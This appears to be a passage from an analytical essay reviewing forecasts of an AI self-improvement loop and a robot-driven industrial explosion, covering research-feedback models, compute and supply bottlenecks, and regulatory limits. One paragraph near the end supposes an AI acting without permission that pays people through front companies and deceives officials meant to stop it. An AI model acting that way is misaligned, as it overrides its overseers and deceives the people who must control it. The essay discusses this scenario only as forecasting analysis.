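Here *E* is research effort, λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers add when they work at the same time, and β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. When AI does the research, *E* is proportional to *A*, so the growth rate of software is proportional to *A* to the power λ − β. This rate rises as software improves only if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if *r* is greater than 1.

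Small differences in *r* add up quickly. The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the current pace.

| *r* | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.5 months | 15 months | 5.4 years | 20 years |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 3.8 years |
| 1.4 | 4.5 months | 2 months | 3 weeks | 1.8 years |

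Chan and colleagues take their values from a study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of *r* for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging the three areas gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is today, but only if *r* stays the same and nothing else runs short. The model also implies infinitely many doublings within 19 months, so it has to fail at some point.

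The estimates of *r* are very uncertain. Ho and Whitfill's 90% intervals are roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and two of the three include values at which the loop fades. They also measured research effort by counting people who published papers, which misses researchers who don't publish. More seriously, their data come from years when computing power was growing very fast, and some software improvements, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, pay off mainly in large models. If computing power stopped growing, *r* would probably be lower than the historical figures suggest. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make to a model after its main training, and including them would raise *r*.

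The λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists normally assume that λ is at most 1, since researchers duplicate one another's work, and Trammell's argument about parallelization suggests that even 1 is too high for millions of AI researchers. But if λ is 1 and *r* is unchanged, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17. The forecast depends much more on whether *r* is above 1.

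### Do more researchers need more chips?

This calculation leaves out the computing power that experiments use. If a million AI researchers have to share the experiments that once kept a thousand people busy, most of them may have little to do. Whitfill and Wu (2025) examine this problem in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Their model is

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\theta A^{\phi}F(K,L)^{\lambda}$$

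where *K* is research compute, *L* is the work of human and AI researchers, and *F* combines the two with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ. The constant θ sets the overall pace, and φ (phi) is the same as 1 − β. Research compute stays fixed, while *L* grows as better algorithms let the company run more AI researchers. The condition for an explosion then depends on σ.

| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion | What it means |
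|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | *r* must be above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | *r* must be above 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of compute in research |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | Ideas must become easier to find as they accumulate |

When the elasticity is above 1, the condition doesn't depend on compute. At exactly 1, compute still slows the loop. If compute has half the weight, *r* must exceed 2, which is higher than any of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. Below 1, the fixed stock of compute limits research effort, so progress can keep accelerating only if each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible because human researchers alone would then be enough to cause an explosion.

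The paper estimates the elasticity from what AI companies bought. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace people with experiments should therefore buy much more computing per employee, and the elasticity measures the size of this response. The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The paper counts 27 firm-years, although the periods it lists add up to only 25.

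The elasticity was 2.58, well above the threshold of 1. Whitfill and Wu then repeated the analysis using the number of experiments nearly the size of the company's largest models, instead of raw computing power. The elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

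The same purchases can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a company can replace people with computing. In an invented example, computing becomes ten times cheaper, wages stay the same, and the largest models become a hundred times bigger, so a full-size experiment costs ten times as much as before. Suppose the company also spends a growing share of its research budget on computing. If we measure its purchases in raw computing, it is spending more on something that became cheaper, which suggests that it can replace people with computing. If we measure them in full-size experiments, it is spending more on something that became more expensive, which suggests that it can't do without those experiments.

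The right unit depends on how well small experiments predict results in large models. Researchers already make such predictions, and AI systems might get better at them. But anyone who had tested the transformer only on small models would have underrated it. Whitfill and Wu's results count somewhat against the raw-computing version, because if that version were right, the elasticity should not have changed when they took the size of the largest models into account.

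The data are too weak to settle the question. Many of the wages come from job advertisements and websites such as Glassdoor, and the staff numbers don't separate researchers from everyone else. The worst problem is that the companies don't publish their research compute. Whitfill and Wu assume that it was always one-third of training compute, because *The Information* had reported this ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption gives every company the same number of full-size experiments every year. The second analysis is supposed to show what happens when experiments become scarcer relative to researchers, but its figure for experiments never changes. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be "badly wrong".

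For the same year, Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split of OpenAI's R&D compute, with 90% going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Different definitions may explain part of the gap. An error in the ratio would matter little if it stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

The higher estimate is also less secure than it looks. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1. Even so, an elasticity slightly below 1 would not limit research much. With equal weights on thinking and computing, research effort could grow about 300-fold before reaching the ceiling.

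Better evidence would not be very hard to get. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give teams random amounts of labour and computing power, perhaps with AI agents in place of staff, and compare the teams' results. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the people, twice the computing power or both.

### Slow steps and the time between generations

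Some parts of AI research may be hard to speed up even with plenty of chips. If a program already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed, better code can at most double its speed. Amdahl's law sets a similar limit when AI can improve only some parts of an algorithm. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts", in which AI quickly exhausts the improvements it is good at finding and then has to wait for progress elsewhere.

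Training is the most important slow step, since the largest runs can take three months or more. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the ninth doubling takes only about two weeks, so a company could not train a new model from scratch for each doubling. It might instead improve the same model repeatedly after its main training, or use more efficient methods to train an equally good model faster, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

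In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that most models treat improvement as continuous, even though an AI system can't use an improvement until a person or program has finished making it. He calls the time taken by one round of improvement the generation time. He proves that ability can reach infinity by a particular date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit in before that date. If there is any minimum generation time, ability stays finite at every date, no matter how much each generation improves on the last.

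This is a stronger version of the reply to Bostrom's curve because it allows the improvements to keep growing, but it doesn't imply that the loop is slow. Suppose each generation takes three months and adds the square of its own ability. In the continuous version of this model, ability becomes infinite in a finite time. In three-month steps, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million within 15 months. Nobody has shown that AI research would bring such returns, but three-month training runs don't rule out an explosion by themselves.

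Ord thinks a less extreme sequence is plausible, in which progress accelerates while AI replaces human work and shortens each generation, settles at a fast but steady exponential rate once generations can get no shorter, and finally levels off. He notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into every year. He warns that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the returns may change later.

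### What the companies report

Companies that sell AI say it already does a lot of the work in AI research. The following figures all come from those companies, and Chan et al. and Cunningham et al. cite them as evidence.

| Company | Self-reported measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of approved code that AI wrote | From low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 |
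| Anthropic | Share of R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision | From about 1% to 26% in roughly half a year, to August 2026 |
| Anthropic | Code merged per engineer per day | About eight times as many lines in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 |
| Anthropic | How often AI made better research decisions than people | From 50% for models released in 2025 to 64% in April 2026 |
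| Anthropic | Engineers' own estimates of how much AI raises their productivity | About fourfold in April 2026 |
| OpenAI | Share of research compute used to run coding AI internally | Up 100-fold in six months, to July 2026 |

These figures show that the companies have changed how they work, but they are much weaker evidence of the pace of discovery. An engineer can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as many improvements, and AI often writes longer programs than a person would. The 100-fold rise may have started from almost nothing. Anthropic used its own models to judge how much of the work AI was leading.

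Outside measurements are less impressive. In a 2026 survey by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. These are still self-assessments, which can be badly wrong. In a 2025 study, AI tools made experienced programmers less productive. The tools have improved greatly since then, but GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

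### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues try to work out how useful AI would have to be for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. In past data, doubling the efficiency of algorithms has the same effect as doubling the computing behind a model, and adds about 4.5 points. They also assume that doubling research effort eventually doubles the efficiency of algorithms (an *r* of 1). Progress therefore sustains itself if a gain of 4.5 points roughly doubles research effort, which requires each point to make research about 15% more productive.

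They then compare this threshold with recent experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released by Anthropic in February 2025. AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity at that time. If it has since made them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, productivity has risen by about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling the efficiency of algorithms would multiply research effort by only about 1.5, and the loop would fade. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make researchers at least nine times as productive over the same 16 points.

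The true figure is probably lower than 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. That estimate is also for a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and covers engineering rather than research as a whole. But 9% is an average since early 2025, and they expect the latest models to add more per point than earlier ones did.

The threshold is uncertain as well. If *r* is 1.4, each point needs to add only about 11%, and if it is 1.9, the top of the range in Chan and colleagues' paper, about 8% is enough. The two papers define research effort slightly differently, so their values of *r* aren't fully comparable, but the result depends on *r*, which nobody has measured well. Both groups conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger, and the evidence is better for the claim that it is getting stronger.

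METR's tests suggest that AI agents quickly run out of ideas. METR asked agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Human contributors' work costs roughly $2,500 per 1% improvement. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Adding more copies of the same agents would therefore achieve little on this task, and the self-improvement loop would depend on each new generation finding improvements that the last one missed.

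### Would skill at AI research carry over to other fields?

The loop could also succeed but produce systems good at little besides AI research. Cunningham and colleagues show that the skills needed to improve algorithms could accelerate without a similar acceleration in skills that matter to the rest of the economy. Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that this would happen. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed thinks AI systems improving themselves inside a data centre would score higher and higher on their tests but do badly at running a company or designing a military drone.

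His main reason is that becoming good at most things takes practice. Programming is unusual because the internet is full of code, which an AI can study and imitate. For most other jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of the work itself. Reed compares learning from these descriptions to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He says that Claude can write convincing advice about the card game Dominion but doesn't play it very well. He also points to Mechanize, a company that makes training exercises for AI. An engineer there typically spends a week on an exercise that fixes a single weakness, which would make little sense if skills carried over easily from one task to another.

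Reed considers three ways in which AI might avoid the need for practice in the real world.

- *Learning from less data.* He replies that for many tasks there is no relevant data at all, so a more efficient learner has nothing to learn from.
- *Simulating the practice.* The AI would have to judge its own performance at tasks it doesn't yet understand. Some of the facts don't exist in advance either, because nobody knows what customers will choose until they have something to choose from.
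- *Learning on the job.* An AI might leave the data centre with few practical skills but learn new ones extremely fast. Reed doubts that AI researchers could tell which learning method was best without a wide range of real problems to test it on.

The first reply goes too far. People often learn a job from a manual and a few weeks of supervised work, so descriptions are of some use to a learner who already has related skills. The third reply is the weakest. A data centre can supply thousands of unfamiliar games, programming languages and mathematical problems, all with reliable scores, and researchers could look for the fastest way to learn them. Cunningham and colleagues mention such a discovery as one way narrow progress could quickly become broad. It might not help much with negotiation or management, but there is no strong reason to assume that it wouldn't.

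Reed's argument about feedback is stronger. Chan and colleagues agree that AI has recently advanced in mathematics and programming by learning from automatic checks of its own attempts, and that fields such as biology may depend on slower and more expensive feedback. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 came after Reed's essay, but they don't count against the argument, because a computer can check a proof.

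AI systems can easily get plenty of practice at AI research, so Reed's objection doesn't stop the self-improvement loop. It does affect what the resulting systems could do when they first start other kinds of work. A very fast learner might need only weeks of practice in an ordinary office job, but much longer in a field such as medicine, where results are slow to arrive. Reed, who admits that some of his claims are "bombastic", expects superintelligence to develop through use across the economy rather than in private.

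### How far software could go

A self-improvement loop must eventually run out of improvements to find. Thorstad suspected that some methods in AI are already close to the best possible. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate in a rough Forethought research note, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, that much room for improvement remains. They think better software could have the same effect as multiplying computing power by about 10¹³ (ten trillion), with a range from 10⁹ to 10¹⁷.

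They estimate that the human brain performs about 10²⁴ calculations while a person grows up and learns, and they assume that training GPT-6, which did not exist at the time, would take 10²⁹. If each of the model's calculations is as useful as one of the brain's, people learn 100,000 times as efficiently as the model, and software could improve by at least that much. They then argue that the brain is far from perfect. People spend little of their lives studying, much of what they learn from is of poor quality, and the brain's evolution was limited by the size of the skull and the energy available from food. They therefore multiply the possible improvement by a further 10⁴ to 10¹².

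The comparison with the brain is reasonable evidence that much more efficient learning is possible, although nobody knows whether engineers can find the brain's methods or equally good ones. The second factor is mostly a guess, and it accounts for more than half of the powers of ten in the central estimate. But the loop could have large effects with far less improvement than that. Chan and colleagues' tenfold acceleration takes nine doublings, a 512-fold improvement, while even the low end of Forethought's range allows about thirty doublings.

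Progress could stop well short of these limits. Ord points out that the best possible neural network may be much worse than the best possible use of the same chips, and that training data may lack the information a system needs to learn certain skills.

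## How fast could factories, power and machines follow?

Even if AI systems improved as far as existing chips allow and produced excellent designs for robots, chips and power stations, today's factories would still have to build the first ones, because nobody has a molecular assembler. Physical output currently takes decades to double. Some forecasters expect an industrial explosion once AI and robots can build more robots, factories and power plants. They think output could then double about every year, and eventually much faster.

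### From directed workers to robot factories

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay from Forethought, describe three stages:

1. AI directs human workers. It might watch a production line through cameras, tell each person what to do next and catch mistakes early.
2. Robots replace the workers, and robot factories produce more robots and more factories.
3. Machines build products atom by atom and copy themselves far faster than a factory could.

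Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain from AI direction partly from how much more the best workers produce than average ones. One reader objected that they assume productivity follows a bell curve, and that the gain could be much larger if a few workers are many times better than the rest. But good direction doesn't give workers manual skill. In the 2025 biology trial, beginners with AI advice did little better than those without it, so this stage may need better AI or more experienced workers.

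The second stage requires AI that can control robots well. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues that robot hardware is already good enough. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with simple hooks. If a machine can do skilled work under human control, it needs only a competent AI controller to do the same work without a person. The argument is good, although remote operators are usually slower than people using their own hands.

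Binder also expects robots to be cheap. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour worth $30 an hour would pay for itself in about six weeks. Even at a quarter of human speed, it would do so in about six months.

### Where the one-year doubling time comes from

Binder calculates the growth rate in a longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). The American government publishes input-output tables that show what about 400 industries buy from one another. Together with data on each industry's equipment and buildings, they show how quickly an economy could reproduce itself if it reinvested everything. The condition is

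$$x = Ax + Dx + gKx$$

Here *x* lists the yearly output of every industry. *A* gives the materials and services each dollar of output uses up, *D* the replacement of worn-out equipment, and *K* the equipment and buildings each dollar of yearly output requires. John von Neumann, who also designed the universal constructor, worked out how to find the mix of industries that allows the highest growth rate *g*.

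Suppose there is only one industry, and each dollar of its yearly output requires a dollar's worth of factories and uses up 40 cents of materials and 6 cents of replacements. The other 54 cents can go into new factories, so the industry grows by 54% a year and, with continuous reinvestment, doubles in about 15 months.

Binder's results for the whole economy come out close to this. Each row of the table adds another cost to the ones above it.

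| Costs included | Doubling time with shifts around the clock and normal downtime | Doubling time with no downtime at all |
|---|---|---|
| Materials, equipment and buildings, with free labour | 10 months | 6 months |
| Robots and computing to replace workers | 11 months | 7 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 12 months | 7 months |
| Delays in delivery and construction | 14 months | 9 months |
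| Goods and services for people to consume | 26 months | 15 months |

Output could grow quickly even if construction were slow. Binder assumes that money spent on a building sits idle for six months on average, which corresponds to about a year of construction. If it sat idle for two years, and equipment took another six months to become useful, output would still double in about 18 months if nothing were consumed. Energy could be a bigger problem than construction. He thinks that quadrupling the economy's capital would use up most of the remaining oil. Without the other delays, an economy running on solar panels and batteries would double in about 18 months, compared with 11 months for one using fossil fuels at present costs.

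The calculation assumes 2017 technology throughout, which probably makes it too pessimistic in the long run. But it is too optimistic in assuming that robots can do every job and that investment always goes to the right place. It also treats each industry as making one product, although a dollar's worth of cable can't substitute for a dollar's worth of lithography machine. A shortage of one specialised part could hold up an industry even if its overall output seems sufficient.

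Binder argues that if robots could do all but one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to the remaining one, and production could grow twenty-fold before labour ran short. Jones and Tonetti, who assume that people stay in their present jobs, put the limit at 3.6-fold for the same 5% of tasks. Binder's figure is right only if the displaced workers can learn the remaining work, which is plausible for cleaning a machine but less so for certifying a reactor.

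Trammell and Korinek also conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, even if machines did no research. So there is fairly wide agreement about what full automation would do, but much less about whether or when it will happen. Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, is an interview with Binder. Someone who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

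### The first doubling takes longest

Today's economy produces too many consumer goods and services, and too few machines, to grow at anything like this rate. Machinery accounts for about 1% of American output but would account for 17% in Binder's fastest-growing economy. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the change while keeping people's consumption at or above its present level. Production of machinery and metals doubles within months because both industries start small. Electricity production takes four to five years to double because the industry is already large and needs a lot of equipment for each extra unit of output. With half of output reinvested and construction delays of six months, it doubles after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later.

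These figures are in years after full automation, and they assume that investors and builders respond at once. But the process doesn't need much support from the old economy. In a simpler model, investing 13% of GDP in self-reproducing industry doubles total output in about five years. Investing only 0.1% delays the doubling to about twelve years, because most of the growth comes from the new industry's own reinvestment.

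In Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Binder discusses why builders in a fast-growing economy would want cheap, disposable infrastructure. If output doubles every year, a given amount of production ten years from now is worth about a thousandth as much as the same production today. A power plant that lasts ten years is therefore almost as valuable as one that lasts a century, and engineers would choose whichever they could finish first.

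### What must double along with the robots

Suppose the world has a million useful robots, and consider two doubling times.

| Years later | Robots, doubling every year | Robots, doubling every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 million | 16 million |
| 2 | 4 million | 256 million |
| 3 | 8 million | 4.1 billion |
| 5 | 32 million | 1 trillion |

At Binder's figure of one kilowatt per robot, 32 million robots would need 32 gigawatts, the output of about thirty large nuclear reactors. The 4.1 billion robots in the right-hand column would use more electricity than the world does now. A trillion robots would need about fifty times all the energy people use now, so three-month doublings would have to stop well before the fifth year.

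Motors, batteries, chips, steel, copper and factory space must also double, and so must the machines and mines that supply them. A stockpile or a more efficient design can cover a shortage for a while, but each further doubling doubles the amount needed.

The part closest to running short is the reducer, a precision gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, an Epoch AI report (Denain and Rivière, 2026), estimates that manufacturers make about three million planetary reducers a year. A typical humanoid robot uses six, so a year's supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids. In the third year of the example, doubling every year requires four million new robots and 24 million planetary reducers, eight times the present supply. Doubling every three months requires more than 7,000 times the present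 supply that year.

Manufacturers made roughly 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and production was doubling every six months. Most buyers wanted them for research or marketing rather than useful work, so this pace may not last. Denain and Rivière also looked at sudden surges in demand. American production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the country mobilised for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year afterwards. Synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry, even with huge government spending.

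The forecast then supposes that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. Three years later, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and 5 to 10 million is plausible if reducer production expands aggressively. Ten million a year would need about twenty factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. New factories take six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries, though an American car plant can switch to a new product in six to ten months. The forecast assumes that ordinary managers and engineers run everything, and it leaves out robots that help build robots.

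Manufacturers would also cut their costs with practice, as Theodore Wright found in aircraft factories. If a superintelligence learned ten times as much from each robot as people do, it would reach any given cost with a tenth as many robots. If the total number of robots built doubled every year, this would save a little over three years. The gain would come only once, and further cost cuts would still depend on building more robots.

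### Chips and chip factories

AI could also increase the computing power that limits its own research, by designing better chips or helping to build more chip factories. Forethought's researchers treat these as two feedback loops separate from the software loop, and both are slower.

A software improvement can reach every installed chip within days, but a better chip design improves only the chips made afterwards. Even if a company's AI finished a design instantly, the first wafers would spend about three months in production. Engineers would then have to test the chips, and most designs need at least one correction. The company would also have to produce enough new chips to add significantly to the millions it already runs. Going from a new design to a useful number of chips would therefore probably take most of a year, though it would not require a new factory if an existing one could make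 them.

Building more factories takes longer still. In January 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors that a new chip factory takes two to three years to build. TSMC planned to invest $52–56 billion that year, but he expected this to add almost nothing to supply in 2026 and only a little in 2027. If software efficiency kept doubling every four and a half months, as it has recently, it would double five to eight times while one factory was built. The chip loops could still matter a great deal, because more chips would allow more experiments, and a fixed limit on experiments might otherwise stop the software loop.

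### Shortages in 2026

Chip factories are only one of several things that AI companies wait for.

- *Memory chips.* Micron, one of the three main manufacturers, said in December 2025 that it could meet only half to two-thirds of demand from several key customers. It began work on a factory in New York in January 2026 and expects the first output around 2030. A factory in Idaho should start in 2027.
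- *Power generation.* GE Vernova, a leading maker of large gas turbines, entered 2026 with orders and reservations for more than 80 gigawatts. It planned to produce about 20 gigawatts a year from the middle of 2026, so it already had about four years of work.
- *Grid connections.* Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power project completed in 2023 had waited nearly five years since asking to connect. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the wait for a large transformer at about two and a half years in 2025.
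- *Data centres.* Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the first sites to use a gigawatt of power would take between one and nearly four years to build. Elon Musk's company xAI opened a smaller one in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, by moving into an empty factory and bringing in mobile gas turbines.

Better planning could shorten some of these waits much more than others.

| Project | What better planning could shorten | What would still take time |
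|---|---|---|
| Chip and memory factories | Layout, ordering, tracing faults | Construction, making and shipping equipment, test wafers |
| Power plants | Choice of site, order of work | Casting turbine parts, assembly, installation |
| Grid connections | Engineering studies, paperwork, use of spare capacity | Making and moving transformers, putting up lines |
| Data centres | Design, delivery schedules, prefabrication | Foundations, wiring, testing |
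| Mines | Finding ore, feasibility studies | Digging, building roads and processing plants |

Faster grid connections could save the most time. Researchers at Duke University calculated in 2025 that the American grid could supply another 76 gigawatts without new power plants if the new customers gave up 0.25% of their yearly consumption when demand was highest. A data centre could do this by postponing less urgent work. Better scheduling can therefore replace the construction of power plants until new customers use up the spare capacity.

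Some physical delays are shorter than they sound. Engineers conventionally test concrete after 28 days, but builders can often continue sooner or use precast sections. Much of the wait for a gas turbine is spent in a queue before manufacturing starts. Turbine makers have been cautious about expanding because earlier booms left them with idle factories, and a guaranteed buyer might persuade them sooner than a better design would. Other delays are harder to avoid. A large transformer can weigh several hundred tonnes, so it may need a special ship and railway wagon. New mines take more than fifteen years on average from discovery to production, according to S&P Global. Most of that time goes on exploration, studies and permits, but building the mine still takes years.

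### Permits, safety and slow adoption

The SunZia power line in the American Southwest took about seventeen years to plan and approve, and builders then finished most of the work in two or three years. AI could write an application in minutes, but nobody would have to approve it any sooner.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest case that people and institutions will keep AI's effects slow. It distinguishes four stages: the invention of AI methods, the innovation that turns them into products, the adoption of those products by individuals and companies, and their diffusion through society, which may require new kinds of organisation, new habits and new laws. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan uses programming as an example: a language model is an invention,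 a code editor that uses it is a product, and early adopters use the editor to make simple apps. Progress at one stage doesn't remove the limits at the next. Factory owners, for instance, took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to rearrange their factories around them.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They collected about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. One reason for caution is that systems that do well in testing can fail in use. A widely used tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

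Safety has limited how quickly self-driving cars improve. Better cars can drive in more places, which provides data for improving them further. But at each stage developers could expand driving only as far as safety allowed, so a process that took hours for a chess program took more than two decades for cars. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same problem wherever AI has to learn from experiments on people or organisations, because society probably won't let those experiments grow quickly and, in their view, shouldn't.

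Liability also makes companies cautious. In October 2023 a robotaxi from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the service the following year. A company that might lose its whole business after one accident has good reason to expand slowly, even if its machines are safer than people on average.

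In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect AI's effects to be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". They think a disappointing or impressive new model should not change anyone's opinion of their thesis. Self-improvement wouldn't change their forecast either, because many of the limits lie outside the AI system. For example, American air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone can see the harm in the delay, because replacing it requires agreement between people that a smarter computer wouldn't by itself bring about.

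### Would the limits hold?

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that the boldest users set the pace, not the most cautious. Hospitals rarely install advanced prediction software, but 76% of doctors in one study had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. The group thinks the users who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces, and that superintelligent AI could help them cut red tape.

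This reply is strong for advice and office work, where a doctor, for example, can ask a chatbot a question in private. It is weaker for infrastructure, because nobody can privately connect a gigawatt data centre to the grid. The AI Futures Project accepts that industry faces more barriers, especially where companies must build robots or convert factories, but doesn't think they are insurmountable.

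On self-driving cars, it points out that teenagers learn to drive in months, so AI could presumably learn from much less data than it does now. But even if an AI drove well, other people would still need evidence that it did. The RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was about as safe as American drivers. Ten thousand cars driving 200 miles a day could do this in less than five months, but somebody must first allow ten thousand unproven cars on the road. Narayanan and Kapoor expect decisions of this kind to be slow.

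Binder thinks competition would overcome such caution. If one American state bans the robots, the factories will move to another, and if the United States bans them, China may still allow them. If production doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead produces four times as much. His simple model supports this, because starting with even a tiny investment delays the explosion by only several years. Governments can also suspend ordinary rules in an emergency, as when they converted car factories to make weapons in the Second World War. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and William MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments would have an advantage in an industrial explosion, even if they had lost the race to develop the AI.

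Competition weakens local rules more than it weakens control of scarce equipment. A small country could welcome robot factories, but it would still need advanced chips from Taiwan and gear reducers for the robots from Japan or China. Export controls have already delayed Chinese chipmaking, so a few governments acting together could probably slow the whole process for some time. Binder replies that the temptation to abandon restraint would never fade. That makes permanent restraint unlikely, but it doesn't show that restraint would fail within the first few years.

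An AI that acted without permission would have no reason to wait for permits, safety tests or a customer's approval. It might pay people through front companies or deceive the officials who were supposed to stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that keeping AI under control is not particularly hard. They also say that someone can accept their economic argument without accepting their argument about safety. But the economic argument depends partly on the safety argument, because rules delay an AI only if people can enforce them. Even an AI that ignored every rule would still have to wait for electrical transformers and chip factories, and large construction sites are hard to hide.

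### The build-out in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a scenario in which a fictional American company develops superintelligence around the end of 2027. The scenario assumes that construction then becomes the bottleneck. In one of its two endings, the United States and China set up special economic zones in early 2028, where AI systems can build a robot economy without the usual red tape. The company buys and converts car factories, and expects to make a million robots a month by mid-2028, including humanoids, self-driving vehicles and assembly-line machines.

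Data centre construction has so far roughly kept pace with the scenario. The scenario gave its leading company two gigawatts of computing in late 2025, and OpenAI later said it had about 1.9 gigawatts that year. The American Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $800 million with four AI companies in the summer of 2025, more than a year before the equivalent event in the scenario.

Robot production is far below a million a month. By Denain and Rivière's figures, the world made about 49,000 humanoids and robotic arms a month in 2025, nearly all of them arms. Tesla announced in January 2026 that it would replace two car production lines in California with one for its Optimus humanoid, and eventually make a million a year there. This resembles the conversion in the scenario, but no superintelligence is in charge of it, and Tesla's past targets for Optimus have been much too optimistic.

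None of this contradicts *AI 2027*, because its robot boom isn't due until 2028 and depends on superintelligence arriving first. But even then, its pace of a million robots a month looks doubtful. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber factory in the spring of 1941, with strong government support, and reached its full rate of about one bomber an hour only in 1944. If the robots were all humanoids of the present kind, production of planetary reducers would have to rise to 24 times its current level within about six months. Simpler robots would need fewer, and a superintelligence might find a substitute. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes full automation and factories that run day and night, yet its total number of robots passes 20 million only in about the fourth year, while the factories in *AI 2027* would reach that total in under two years at a million a month.
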